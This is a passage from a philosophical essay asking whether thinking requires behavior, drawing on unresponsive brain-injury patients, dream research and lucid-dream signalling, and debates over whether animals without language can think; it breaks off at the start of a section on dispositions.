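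The calculation also assumes that the bedside examination classified patients correctly, but some might have squeezed a hand when asked on a better day. The 353 patients also do not represent everyone with a severe brain injury. Some were in the study because their families had enrolled them, and the share of unresponsive patients with positive tests ranged from 2% to 45% across centers.

*Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a later review of 94 studies by Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, found that 31.5% of unresponsive patients passed tests that required them to follow commands. The rate was lower in studies with stricter rules and higher in studies with more EEG sessions per patient. More sessions give a patient more chances to be tested when she is alert, but they also increase the chance of a false positive.

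### Whether imagining on request is an action

If Owen's patient did what he asked, she began imagining tennis when she heard the instruction, continued for half a minute and stopped at the cue to rest. She could presumably have ignored him. These are good reasons to count her imagining as an action. But an observer could detect it only by measuring her brain activity, so it was not outward behavior.

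Someone who thinks that thought requires behavior could reply that the patient was behaving inwardly. Ryle, who allowed that people could exercise know-how covertly, might have agreed. But if silent imagining counts as behavior, the claim is no longer about anything other people could observe, and it comes close to the claim that thinking requires thinking. A more interesting version is that a thinker must have some voluntary control over its thoughts. These tests can't support that version, because they detect only thinkers who have such control.

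The patients are further counterexamples to the ability claim, since at least some of them think but cannot currently express it outwardly. They are weaker evidence against the disposition claim. A woman who imagines tennis when asked would probably squeeze a hand too, if the signal reached her muscles. McDonough describes some evidence that the condition involves damage to fibers linking the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with the areas that plan movement. The damage might destroy her readiness to respond or only block it.

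Equipment may eventually let such patients act outwardly. In October 2026 Columbia University Irving Medical Center reported, in *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice*, that intensive-care patients who didn't respond at the bedside had raised and lowered a tone through EEG electrodes on the scalp, much as the German patient with ALS did through implanted ones. About one in three managed it, according to Lenz's *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* (2026). Going from changing a tone to answering questions is still a large step.

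### Patients who cannot follow instructions

A patient can think and still be unable to follow instructions. A woman whose stroke has destroyed her understanding of language might recognize her daughter's voice, wonder why she can't move and picture her own kitchen, but she couldn't picture it on request. *From detection to decision* points out that problems with motivation can also hide consciousness at the bedside. A patient who doesn't want to cooperate won't pass a brain test that depends on following instructions either. Both patients would get the same result as someone with no thoughts at all.

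Some researchers use passive tests, in which they play speech or other sounds and look for a normal brain response. In the review of 94 studies, 35% of patients passed these tests. The tests don't require cooperation, but they are weaker evidence of thought, because a brain can process words to some extent without the person thinking about them.

Few hospitals can offer these tests, and official guidance on them is cautious. Hawkins writes that many professional societies now recommend routine testing for cognitive motor dissociation, but Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues say the European and American guidelines make only weak recommendations. The European guideline recommends that doctors consider fMRI or EEG tasks as part of a wider assessment, and the American one allows them when bedside results remain unclear.

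A false negative can do very serious harm. McDonough reports that about 70% of intensive-care deaths from traumatic brain injury follow the withdrawal of life support, often within three days. Hawkins argues that doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, whatever their scans show. One can accept this rule for acting under uncertainty without believing that most of these patients are thinking. When families ask the neurologist David Fischer whether a patient knows they are there, he tells them he doesn't know, because the tests can detect consciousness but can't rule it out.

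Patients who recover can sometimes confirm that they were aware while unresponsive. The neurologist Michael Young interviewed a recovered patient who vividly remembered conversations from when the people around him hadn't realized he was aware. Like Scott Smith after the curare experiment, he could report what he had taken in only once he could speak again.

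## Report: whether dreamers think and experience while asleep

Most people, like the patient Young interviewed, have woken up with a story about a time when they lay still and answered nobody. A woman might say in the morning that she dreamed she missed a train, worried about being late for a meeting and worked out that a taxi would be quicker. If she really did worry and work this out while asleep, then people think without behaving whenever they dream. But she can tell the story only after she wakes, and two American philosophers, Norman Malcolm and Daniel Dennett, doubted for very different reasons that such stories describe experiences people have in their sleep.

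### Malcolm's argument

Descartes believed that people reason in their sleep, and that a geometer could discover a sound proof while asleep. Malcolm (1959), in *Dreaming*, tried to show that claims like these make no sense. He began with the sentence "I am asleep". A sleeping man might utter these words, but Malcolm denied that the man could use them to claim that he was asleep. No court would accept them as evidence that he had been sleeping, and it would be ridiculous to wonder whether he was lying. Someone who asserts something is aware of saying it, and Malcolm assumed that someone who is aware of saying something is not asleep, so the assertion would be false whenever anyone made it.

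A sleeper might still think the words "I am asleep" without saying them. Malcolm replied by asking how anyone could find out that a man understands the sentence as a description of his own state. We would have to know that he said it to himself, with awareness, while asleep, but whatever showed the awareness would also show that he was awake. His testimony the next morning wouldn't help, because we could rely on it only if we already knew that he could apply the sentence correctly. Nor would it help that he correctly says "He is asleep" of other people, because he goes by what Malcolm lists as signs of sleep, such as closed eyes, regular breathing and a failure to react to noises, and he can't check himself for these.

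Malcolm then extended the argument from this one judgment to all judgments, and from judging to reasoning, imagining, fear and every other mental act or state except dreaming itself. In outline, the general argument is:

1. It makes sense to say that someone is judging something only if something could show that he is.
2. Whatever showed that a person was judging something would also show that he was not fully asleep.
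3. So nothing could show that a person was judging something while fully asleep.
4. So it makes no sense to say that a person judged anything while fully asleep.

Step 2 is plausible if being asleep just means showing no awareness, but "asleep" may mean less than that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* uses David Rosenthal's distinction between a creature's being awake and responsive and its having a conscious mental state. A sleeper is unresponsive to the world around her, but she may still have conscious mental states.

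Step 1 is the more important premise, and it comes close to the ability claim. Malcolm knew that people who are awake often keep their thoughts to themselves, but he pointed out that they could have expressed them, whereas a sleeper could not. The same was true of the German patient with ALS between February and June 2019, and he was almost certainly thinking. One could weaken step 1 so that evidence from a later time counts, but then the woman's story about the train counts too. *Malcolm on dreaming* (1971) makes a related point about stoics. A sleeper can't show her experiences while remaining sound asleep, and a stoic can't show his while remaining stoical, but nobody concludes that stoics feel nothing. (The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a whole society of such people.)

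### What Malcolm denied

Malcolm did not deny that people dream. He held that, in the basic sense of the word, a person can dream only while asleep, and that we establish that he dreamt from the dream he tells on waking. So a person can sleep soundly for an hour and have dreamt during that hour. Sutton, in *Dreaming*, points out that Malcolm did not equate the dream with the story told afterward.

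Malcolm denied that a dream shows what the sleeper thought or felt at the time. He thought that a man who was afraid in a dream need not have been afraid while asleep, just as a man who climbed a mountain in a dream need not have climbed one while asleep. He also thought it senseless to ask at what minute a dream began or how long it lasted. These claims were about sound sleep. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) notes, he regarded people who walk or talk in their sleep as partly awake, so nothing they did could count against his view.

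The comparison with the mountain is weaker than it looks, because climbing requires a mountain and moving limbs, which the sleeper doesn't have, while fear doesn't obviously require anything a sleeper lacks. Similarly, a woman who dreams that she is adding 17 and 25 and gets 42 seems to have done the sum.

Malcolm's point does hold for some verbs. Someone can dream that she has proved a theorem without having proved anything, because a proof has to be correct. Ernest Sosa similarly holds that dreamers only make believe, so on his view the woman imagined that her train had left but didn't believe it. Even if Sosa is right, dreamers still think, because imagining is a kind of thinking.

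### Putnam's reply

Malcolm was writing soon after physiologists had discovered what looked like an outward sign of dreaming. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that sleepers' eyes have periods of rapid, jerky movement. When they woke people during these periods, they heard detailed dreams 20 times out of 27. When they woke people whose eyes were still, the sleepers remembered nothing 19 times out of 23. In 1957 William Dement and Kleitman proposed using this stage, now known as *REM sleep* (for "rapid eye movement"), to study dreaming objectively. Malcolm objected that they were no longer studying dreaming. He argued that the ordinary concept depends on what people say when they wake up, so anyone who adopted a different test had adopted a different concept.

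Putnam replied in 1962 with the example of multiple sclerosis. The disease is hard to diagnose because few patients have all the symptoms and other diseases have similar ones. If doctors discovered that a particular virus causes it, they would have a new test for the same disease. By Malcolm's standard they would now be talking about something else, which is hard to believe. Thomas Nagel had already objected more simply that even if Malcolm was right about how we use the word "experience", that would not show whether anything goes on in our minds while we dream.

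The later history of dream research supports Putnam. According to figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people report dreams after 81.9% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% of awakenings from other stages. If researchers had redefined dreaming as whatever happens in REM sleep, they would have had to say that the 43% were not dreams. Instead, many concluded that people can dream in any stage. Sutton also describes patients, found by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who stopped dreaming after damage to the front or back of the brain although their REM sleep continued. Researchers could correct their first test for dreaming, REM sleep, only because they already had some idea of what they were testing for.

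But they made these corrections by believing what people said when they woke up. Putnam showed that we can learn about dreams from physiology if these reports are broadly true, and Dennett questioned whether they are.

### Dennett's cassettes

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreaming* (2019) presents Dennett as continuing Malcolm's line of thought, but the two disagreed completely about the role of science. In *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976), Dennett argued that research, but not our memories of dreams, could settle whether we have experiences while asleep.

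He imagined that scientists had found three processes in the sleeping brain. One composes the dream, another presents it to the sleeper, and a third stores it in memory. He then suggested that the brain might skip the presentation, composing the story unconsciously and loading it into memory like a cassette ready to be played. The woman would first become aware of the missed train when she woke and seemed to remember it. Her memory would be the same on either theory, so she couldn't use it to tell which was true.

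Dennett supported this with a dream of his own, in which he searched for a neighbor's goat for some time before it bleated, just as his alarm clock went off. In a more famous case, the French scholar Alfred Maury had a long dream about the Revolution that ended at the guillotine, and woke to find that his headboard had fallen on his neck. It is hard to see how either dream could have been building up to an event that hadn't happened yet. Dennett suggested that the brain may choose or assemble a suitable story at the moment of waking.

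The anecdotes are weak evidence. People remember a striking coincidence and forget the many mornings when the alarm interrupted something unrelated. Sounds can also enter a dream before the sleeper wakes. Experimenters have found that flashes of light, spoken words and sprays of water turn up in dreams. At most, cases like Maury's show that the brain makes up some dreams on waking.

Dennett also said there would be good reason to change his mind and count dreams as experiences if people turned out to be more or less paralyzed while dreaming, with most of the brain areas that govern waking activity still working. REM sleep comes close to this. The muscles lose nearly all their tone (*atonia*), while electrical activity in the brain looks much as it does during waking. Areas for vision, movement and emotion are highly active, although parts of the frontal and parietal lobes are fairly quiet.

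Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, thinks a determined skeptic could accept all of this and still attribute the activity to unconscious composition. In her view, no evidence can rule out the cassette theory once we give dream reports no weight, so Dennett was wrong to treat the question as an ordinary empirical one.

Windt argues that we should trust dream reports because they are best explained as memories of experiences during sleep. The cassette theory does without these experiences, but it has to add a special way of forming memories of things nobody experienced. It also fits badly with some clinical findings. If a dream were only a memory that appears on waking, we would expect people to stop dreaming when their memory fails. But some patients stop dreaming without amnesia, and some people with amnesia still describe images they see as they fall asleep.

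Windt doesn't trust all dream reports equally. The best come from people whom researchers wake in a laboratory and question at once. General opinions about dreams are much less reliable. For example, Eric Schwitzgebel found that between about 1930 and 1960 people mostly said they dreamt in black and white, while before and after they mostly said they dreamt in color. Windt points out that this casts doubt on people's general beliefs about their dreams, but not on their reports of a dream they have just had.

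Her explanation is the better one, but dream reports are harder to check than Scott Smith's memories of the curare experiment, because nobody else could observe the woman's dream and confirm that the train had left. If Dennett were right, it would be doubtful whether dreaming was thinking. Her brain would have put together a story about a train, but she couldn't have doubted the story or reasoned from it until she woke up.

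### Signals from lucid dreamers

Researchers can avoid relying entirely on memory if the dreamer communicates during the dream. In a *lucid dream* the dreamer knows she is dreaming, and she can often decide what to do. The atonia of REM sleep spares the muscles that move the eyes, and when a lucid dreamer looks left or right in her dream, her real eyes move too. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Keith Hearne in Britain and Stephen LaBerge in the United States independently used these eye movements to let dreamers send messages. Their volunteers agreed beforehand to look left, right, left and right as soon as they became lucid. Electrodes near their eyes picked up the signal while other recordings showed they were in REM sleep.

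The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recording in which one of LaBerge's volunteers made five signals. He first signaled that he was dreaming. He then flew about in the dream and signaled that he had woken up, but he had only dreamt that he was awake. When he realized this, he signaled again that he was dreaming, but he made too many eye movements, so he sent a corrected signal. He gave the fifth signal when he really woke up. He described all of this before anyone showed him the recording.

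LaBerge also asked dreamers to signal, count to ten and signal again. The interval between the signals was about as long as it would have been if they were awake. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole dream appears in memory at the moment of waking.

Dennett had suggested that a lucid dream might be only another story the brain composes, in this case about knowing that one is dreaming. A defender could add that the brain was unconsciously following instructions received the evening before. An experiment published in 2021 by Karen Konkoly and her colleagues makes this much less plausible, because the dreamers had to answer questions they hadn't heard in advance.

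Four laboratories, in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands, tested 36 people. When a sleeper signaled a lucid dream during REM sleep, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions or simple arithmetic problems, which the sleeper could answer by moving the eyes or facial muscles. One sleeper, asked for eight minus six, looked left and right twice. The researchers asked 158 questions and received 29 correct answers (18%), 5 wrong ones and 28 that they couldn't interpret. The other 96 questions (61%) got no answer. Of the 34 clear answers, 85% were correct, far more than guessing would produce.

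To subtract six from eight, a sleeper has to take in the question, work out the answer and remember how to send it. Doing arithmetic on request is thinking, even if it happens unconsciously and whether or not it involves any experience. Unanswered questions are much less informative, because the dreamer may not have heard the question or may have stopped being lucid. Similarly, many of the patients in Bodien and colleagues' study failed a brain test although they could follow commands.

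Malcolm could reply that these people were not sound asleep. One study gives this some support, since it found that lucid dreamers' brain activity was partly like REM sleep and partly like wakefulness. But if any signal shows that the signaler isn't sound asleep, no experiment could have found a sound sleeper who was thinking. The dreamers did arithmetic while almost completely paralyzed and unaware of the room, apart from an occasional question.

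The dreamers signaled with eye movements, which are outward behavior, so these experiments provide good evidence of thought in dreams but no counterexample to the ability claim. A dreamer who can't signal would be a counterexample. Most dreamers can't, because they don't realize they are dreaming and so have no reason to send anyone a message.

### Ordinary and forgotten dreams

A skeptic could accept that lucid dreamers think but deny that other dreamers do. Some frontal areas of the brain are more active in lucid dreams than in ordinary ones, so perhaps lucid dreamers have in effect woken up during a process that is normally unconscious.

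One of LaBerge's dream reports suggests that dreamers can be conscious before they realize they are dreaming. The dreamer was crawling along a sidewalk in San Francisco and wondered why. The dreamer then became afraid, reflected that people walk upright there in real life, and concluded that this must be a dream. The puzzlement and reasoning are hard to explain if the dreamer became conscious only on reaching that conclusion. But the report was still made after the event, and an eye signal can confirm only that someone was lucid when she made it, not what she was thinking five minutes earlier.

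Other researchers have looked for signs of ordinary dreams in the brain. In a 2017 study, Francesca Siclari and her colleagues recorded sleepers' brain activity with 256 electrodes, woke them repeatedly and asked what had just been going through their minds. When people reported a dream, whether from REM or non-REM sleep, the slow waves typical of deep sleep had usually been weaker in a region toward the back of the brain. The team then monitored this region in seven people during non-REM sleep and predicted, before waking them, whether they would report a dream. The predictions were right 87% of the time. In 2025 another group pooled 2,643 awakenings of 505 people from 20 datasets and found that EEG recordings could predict reports of experience in both kinds of sleep.

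Brain activity also provides some evidence about what people dream of. Windt describes a 2013 study by Horikawa and colleagues, who collected about 200 reports from three people as they fell asleep in an fMRI scanner. The researchers trained a computer program on brain activity recorded while the same people were awake and looking at pictures. The program then predicted which objects appeared in the reports with about 60% accuracy. This suggests that seeing a thing in a dream involves some of the same brain activity as really seeing it, though the program's accuracy falls far short of what reading someone's dreams would require.

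All these studies test their predictions against what people say on waking, so they can't refute someone who distrusts every report. They also can't distinguish a sleeper who didn't dream from one who dreamed and forgot. In one study, more than a third of reports from non-REM sleep were of "white dreams", in which people felt sure they had been dreaming but could remember nothing about it. If memories of dreams can fade this far within seconds, people probably forget some dreams so completely that they don't know they dreamed. We can't use lucid dreams to find out how many of these forgotten dreams there are or how much thinking goes on in them.

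We can still reasonably infer that people have dreams they don't remember. Suppose a sleeper's brain shows the usual signs of dreaming at three in the morning. She describes a dream if a researcher wakes her then, but remembers nothing the next day if nobody does. It would be very strange if her having an experience at three o'clock depended on whether someone woke her a moment later.

### When sleepers act out their dreams

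During REM sleep, the brainstem suppresses the nerve cells that drive the muscles, so people usually lie still even when they dream of running or fighting. The French physiologist Michel Jouvet and his colleagues showed this in cats by damaging the part of the brainstem responsible. The cats still went into REM sleep, but they got up, stalked and attacked things that weren't there, and took little notice of the real objects around them. Some people also lose the paralysis, in a condition known as *REM sleep behavior disorder*. They may run or fight in their sleep, and when they wake up they often describe a dream of running or fighting off an attacker.

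The patients are better evidence than the cats because they can report what they dreamed. The cats' lesions might simply release a hunting routine that involves no dream. Even in people, it is unclear how closely movements usually match dreams, and sometimes a movement may cause the dream, as when a sleeper kicks and then dreams of football. Still, when a man punches the air and then says he dreamed he was fighting a burglar, the simplest explanation is that he was trying to hit the burglar.

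If so, ordinary dreamers probably have similar tendencies that paralysis blocks, and the disposition claim can accommodate dreams in REM sleep. We can't test for these tendencies by waking the dreamer, although we could test for Smith's by waiting for the curare to wear off. Once the woman wakes, she no longer thinks she has missed her train, so she doesn't call a taxi. To find out what her dream disposes her to do, we would have to remove the paralysis without ending the dream, which is roughly what happens in REM sleep behavior disorder.

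Dreams are stronger evidence against the other claims. A single forgotten dream refutes the performance claim if that claim covers every thought, but not the looser version, which covers only thinkers. An ordinary dreamer in REM sleep also counts against the ability claim, because in that state she can't speak or run, and no one can tell from her eye movements what she is thinking.

It is less clear that the disposition claim can accommodate dreams outside REM sleep. In non-REM sleep, the muscles keep some of their tone and people sometimes walk or talk, so atonia does not explain why a woman lies still while dreaming. Her brain may block the dream before it becomes a command to move. But dreams reported from these stages are often more like repetitive thinking than an adventure, and perhaps such thoughts have no tendency to produce movement. A supporter of the disposition claim could reply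 that she is at least disposed to describe her thoughts if someone wakes her, but that reply works only for dreams she would remember.

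## Language: whether animals that cannot speak can think

Most of the dreamers and patients described so far could report what they had been thinking once they woke up, recovered or learned to use a device. A dog can never do this, but it can run, dig and bark, so it satisfies even the performance claim if these movements express thoughts. Animals therefore test a different requirement, that a thinker must have language. This bears on the main question because speaking and signing are kinds of behavior. If thinkers need a language they can share with others, they probably also need some disposition to behave, but they might need other kinds of behavior even if they don't need such a language.

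### Speech as a sign of thought

Descartes thought that nothing an animal does shows that it thinks. In a letter of 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle, which is in the *Selected Correspondence of Descartes*, he pointed out that we walk and eat without thinking about it, and that we put out our hands when we fall even if we have resolved not to. An animal could do such things without thinking too. He granted that animals do some things better than we do, but he didn't take this as a sign of thought, since a clock tells the time better than we can.

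Descartes made one exception, for words or other signs that are relevant to the topic at hand and don't merely express a passion such as fear or hunger. He included other signs because deaf people use them as others use speech. The requirement of relevance excludes the chatter of parrots. The condition about passions excludes a magpie that has learned to greet its mistress because she always feeds it when it does, since the greeting only expresses its hope of food.

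Descartes then inferred that animals have no thoughts. Dogs convey their passions to us, he argued, so they would also convey their thoughts if they had any. He had argued similarly in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), in a passage reprinted in Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language*, that talking takes very little reason, so animals must have none. But talking may take an ability that a thinking animal could lack. A dog that shows its hunger gets fed, but it isn't obvious what it would gain by telling us that a cat is in a tree.

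Descartes was more cautious in 1649, when he wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that "speech is the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body." He now said that nobody could prove whether animals think, only that it was more probable that they were machines. One of his reasons was that thinking animals would need immortal souls, which he found hard to believe of worms and flies.

Descartes treated speech as evidence of thought, not as a requirement for it. He told another correspondent that the soul could have rational love, joy and sadness without a body. He therefore came very close to holding that thinking requires no capacity for behavior, although he is the philosopher most famous for denying thought to animals because they don't talk.

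### The dog and the oak tree

Norman Malcolm denied that people judge anything in their sleep, but he accepted that dogs can think. In *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972), he described a dog chasing a cat toward an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up into the oak. We would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that we would almost certainly be right.

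However, he distinguished thinking that something is so from *having the thought* that it is so. The dog thinks that the cat is in the oak, but it does not have that thought, because having a thought requires language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained the distinction by saying that the dog is aware of something, while a person who has the thought is also aware of being aware of it.

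Malcolm's distinction fits how we talk, since it would be odd to say that the thought had just struck the dog. But Nagel's objection to Malcolm's theory of dreams applies here too, because how we talk doesn't determine what goes on in the dog's mind. The distinction also allows that animals do a good deal of thinking. If a dog can believe that a cat is in a tree and act on that belief, then some thinking doesn't require language.

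In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson denied that the dog believes anything. He used the word "thoughts" for all *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes toward something being the case, such as believing, hoping or fearing that the cat is in the oak.

Suppose a dog seems to believe that a cat went up an oak, and the oak is the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson could make no sense of asking which of these the dog believes. He added that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. We have no idea how to tell whether a dog has most of these, and without them we have no clear reason to say its belief is about a tree.

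*Davidson on Believers* (2015), by the philosopher Adina Roskies, points out that even if thoughts and sentences both have precise contents, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences have thoughts. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so precise. And behavior can tell us more than Davidson allowed. If the dog went straight to the same oak the next time it lost a cat, even though the scent led elsewhere, this would suggest it was relying on its memory of the place. No experiment is likely to show that it thinks of the oak *as* an oak, but it may classify things in ways we have no words for.

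Davidson agreed that we can often predict what a dog will do by supposing that it has beliefs. But he pointed out that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might predict a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an airplane, and would be wrong about the desire. The missile moves as it does because people with that desire built it. So successful prediction doesn't prove belief. A dog, however, has no builder whose desires could explain its behavior, and Davidson conceded that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than to suppose they have beliefs.

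### Davidson's main argument

Davidson had claimed in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets someone else's speech. *Rational Animals* gives his fullest argument for a link with language, which Roskies sets out roughly like this:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
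4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson supported step 2 with an example. In it, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, but empties the pocket and finds none. If he is surprised, and not merely startled, he notices a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He therefore believes that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

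Animals that cannot speak can probably think. A dog barking at an oak because it thinks a cat is up there can stop and run to a nearby maple when it sees the cat in that tree instead. The dog has to change its mind about where the cat is, but it can do that without thinking about its own mind.

Young children provide a more direct objection to step 2. To test whether a child understands belief, psychologists often tell a story in which a girl leaves a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she is away. They then ask where the girl will look for it. Most children under about four choose the box, where the marble is. Yet Roskies notes that two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed." If failing the test shows that these children lack the concept of belief, then they have beliefs without having that concept.

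Davidson could reply that he meant something less demanding than what this test measures. He connected the concept of belief with the idea of objective truth, so perhaps a believer needs to grasp only that it can be wrong. This makes step 2 more plausible but step 3 harder to defend, because it is unclear why a creature would need language to grasp that.

Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show this and offered an analogy instead. If he were bolted to the earth, he would know the direction of many objects but not their distance. Because he can move, he can work out the distance by taking bearings from two places. He suggested that two creatures who communicate about an object similarly give each other a second position, which lets each come to think of the object as it really is.

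Roskies objects that acting together might do this as well as talking does. She adds that we can't use another person as a second point of view unless we already take that person to be part of a world outside us. The analogy also has a weakness, since one person can take both bearings by walking from one position to another. An animal might likewise learn that appearances mislead by looking at something and then touching it.

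Davidson discussed an example from the philosopher Donald Weiss that gives another reason to doubt step 3. Arthur is an extraterrestrial "superdog" who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. One day he heats an unfamiliar metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits staring for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Davidson accepted that if Arthur is surprised, Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them. Davidson therefore had to deny that Arthur is surprised, but the only support for this in the story is that Arthur can't talk.

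Roskies thinks experiments on babies refute step 3. In one, Karen Wynn put a toy behind a screen while five-month-old infants watched, and then added a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. This shows that the infants expected two toys. It is less clear that they were surprised in Davidson's sense, since babies could stare at something unexpected without thinking that they had been mistaken.

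Steps 2 and 3 therefore both hold only if "the concept of belief" means something modest in step 2 and something more sophisticated in step 3, and that change of meaning makes the argument invalid. *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (Couto 2022) defends Davidson by reading him as a skeptic who held only that we can never confirm that animals think. That position is easier to defend, but Davidson did say that only creatures with a language can think. He also gave at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think", although he later called the title tendentious.

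Separately from his view about language, Davidson wrote that there is no thought without a very complex pattern of behavior, and that a thinker must be able to express many thoughts. If "able" has its strict sense, the German patient with ALS is a counterexample, but Davidson could have meant it more loosely. His reason was that we can identify someone's thought only by fitting it into a network of other thoughts, for which we need evidence from behavior. This is a reason to think that an observer needs the behavior, but it doesn't show that the thinker does.

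### Chimpanzees that weigh evidence

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hanna Schleihauf, Emily Sanford and their colleagues tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda can tell strong evidence from weak. They hid food in one of two boxes, gave each animal a clue and let it choose. Then they gave it a clue that pointed to the other box and let it choose again. Some clues were strong, such as a glimpse of the food through a window, and others were weak, such as a rattle when someone shook the box. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger than the first and to keep their choice when it was weaker.

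In another experiment the researchers gave chimpanzees a clue and then undermined it, for example by showing them that a stone had made the rattling noise. The chimpanzees then relied on that clue less. This is hard to explain as a habit of going to whichever box rattles, because the rattle was the same and only its significance had changed.

The researchers concluded that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. Davidson would have asked whether they think about their own beliefs, and the results don't settle that, because a chimpanzee could reason only about boxes and stones without thinking about itself. But it is still reasoning to take into account that stones rattle too, and a creature that reasons is thinking even if it lacks the concept of belief.

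### People who lose language

People who lose their language through brain damage provide a different kind of evidence. In *global aphasia*, usually caused by a large stroke in the left half of the brain, a person can hardly speak or understand speech, and usually cannot read or write. In their review *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson report that some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logical puzzles and reason about causes. Brain scans of healthy people show little activity in the language areas during such tasks.

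In 2005, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably tell who did what to whom in sentences like "The dog bit the boy", where either could have bitten the other. But they could subtract 13 from 59, knew that this differs from subtracting 59 from 13, and could work out sums with brackets, in which the order of the steps matters. In an earlier study by Varley and Michael Siegal, a man with similar problems passed tests about what someone with a false belief would do.

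These people think, though they fail or nearly fail Descartes's test. Their cases also show that the earlier example of the woman who recognizes her daughter's voice after losing her understanding of language is realistic. They are evidence against the idea that all thinking is silent speech. But Davidson did not hold that idea, and he denied that each thought needs a sentence to express it. He could say that these people are thinkers because they learned to think when they had language.

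Some deaf adults in Nicaragua provide better evidence about this reply. They grew up without an established sign language and, as children, helped create a new one, which at first had few signs for mental states. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that these adults often failed tests of false belief, but did better two years later, after they had learned more signs for mental states. This suggests that language helps people acquire a full concept of belief, as we would expect if Davidson's step 3 is true. But these adults had jobs and friends, and they plainly had beliefs before they could pass the tests, which counts against step 2.

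### Learning without acting

Few animal experiments test whether behavior is necessary for thinking, because psychologists usually find out what an animal knows by watching what it does. In Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik's 1930 study, some rats learned a maze before their behavior showed it. The rats went through the maze, which had 14 junctions, once a day. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Another group found nothing for ten days and kept making many mistakes. When this second group found food on the eleventh day, their mistakes dropped almost at once to about the level of the rats that had been fed all along.

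The unfed rats must have learned a good deal about the maze before they showed it, which psychologists call *latent learning*. This fits the disposition claim well, since these rats would have taken the right turns earlier if there had been food to run for. It shows less about thinking, because a rat might have pictured the route ahead and chosen its turns, or it might have learned separately at each junction which way led on. All the rats also learned by running through the maze.

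Richard Solomon and Lucille Turner (1962) tested whether dogs could learn without moving. They first taught dogs to press a panel with their heads when a visual signal warned of an electric shock. They then paralyzed the dogs with curare, kept them breathing artificially and played them two tones, only one of which came with shocks. The dogs had never pressed the panel in response to a tone, but after the drug wore off, they pressed it when they heard the tone that had come with shocks, and much less often when they heard the other.

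The dog experiment was better controlled than Scott Smith's report of what he heard under curare, because the experimenters chose what the dogs could learn and tested it without relying on anyone's memory. But it is much weaker evidence of thought, because the dogs only had to connect a sound with pain, and even sea slugs can learn to connect a touch with a shock. It does show that an animal can acquire a new disposition to act while it is unable to act.

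Chongxi Lai and his colleagues came closer to detecting thought itself in a 2023 experiment with rats. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, fire when a rat is in particular places. The researchers recorded these cells while rats ran on a treadmill through a virtual arena, and trained a computer program to work out a rat's location from the pattern of firing. They then disconnected the treadmill from the display, so running no longer moved the rat through the arena. In one task, the rat could reach a goal only by producing the firing pattern for that place. In another, it stayed in place in the arena and used the patterns to move an object to a goal. The rats succeeded at both tasks and could hold the object at its goal for several seconds.

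The program responded to patterns that the program had learned while the rats were exploring, so to move the object a rat had to activate its own representation of a place where it was not. This makes it less likely that the rats simply learned, by trial and error, to produce whatever activity brought a reward. Similar patterns for distant places occur spontaneously when rats rest or sleep, so their presence alone would not show thinking. But in this experiment the rats produced them when they were useful, sustained them and changed them when the goal changed. This resembles what Owen's patient did when she imagined walking through her house, although nobody could ask the rats what they were imagining, if anything.

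The display moved only because the rats had electrodes in their brains, which raises the same question as the German patient's spelling about whether this counts as behavior. The rats were healthy animals that had learned the arena by running around it, and they would presumably have run to the goal if the treadmill had still worked. The experiment therefore separates thinking about a place from going there, but not from being disposed to go.

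## Dispositions that are blocked, removed or never shown

Smith under curare, the German patient before he could spell and a woman dreaming in REM sleep all give us good reason to believe that people can think when they cannot act. Someone who still holds that thinking requires behavior can reply that something blocked the behavior in each case. Perhaps a thinker needs only a tendency to behave, which an obstacle can keep from showing. This disposition claim is a reasonable fallback because it explains why Smith talked once the drug wore off. Whether it succeeds depends on what having a disposition requires.

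### The simple conditional analysis

The obvious account is this:

*x* is disposed to give response *R* to stimulus *S* if and only if *x* would give *R* if *S* occurred.

Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this *simple conditional analysis*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). It is right about most fragile glasses, which would break if someone struck them. But Smith would not have answered a question during his total paralysis, so by this analysis he wasn't disposed to answer, and the disposition claim would fail for the same reason as the ability claim. Anyone who defends the disposition claim by saying that Smith was still disposed to answer must therefore reject the analysis.

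### Finks

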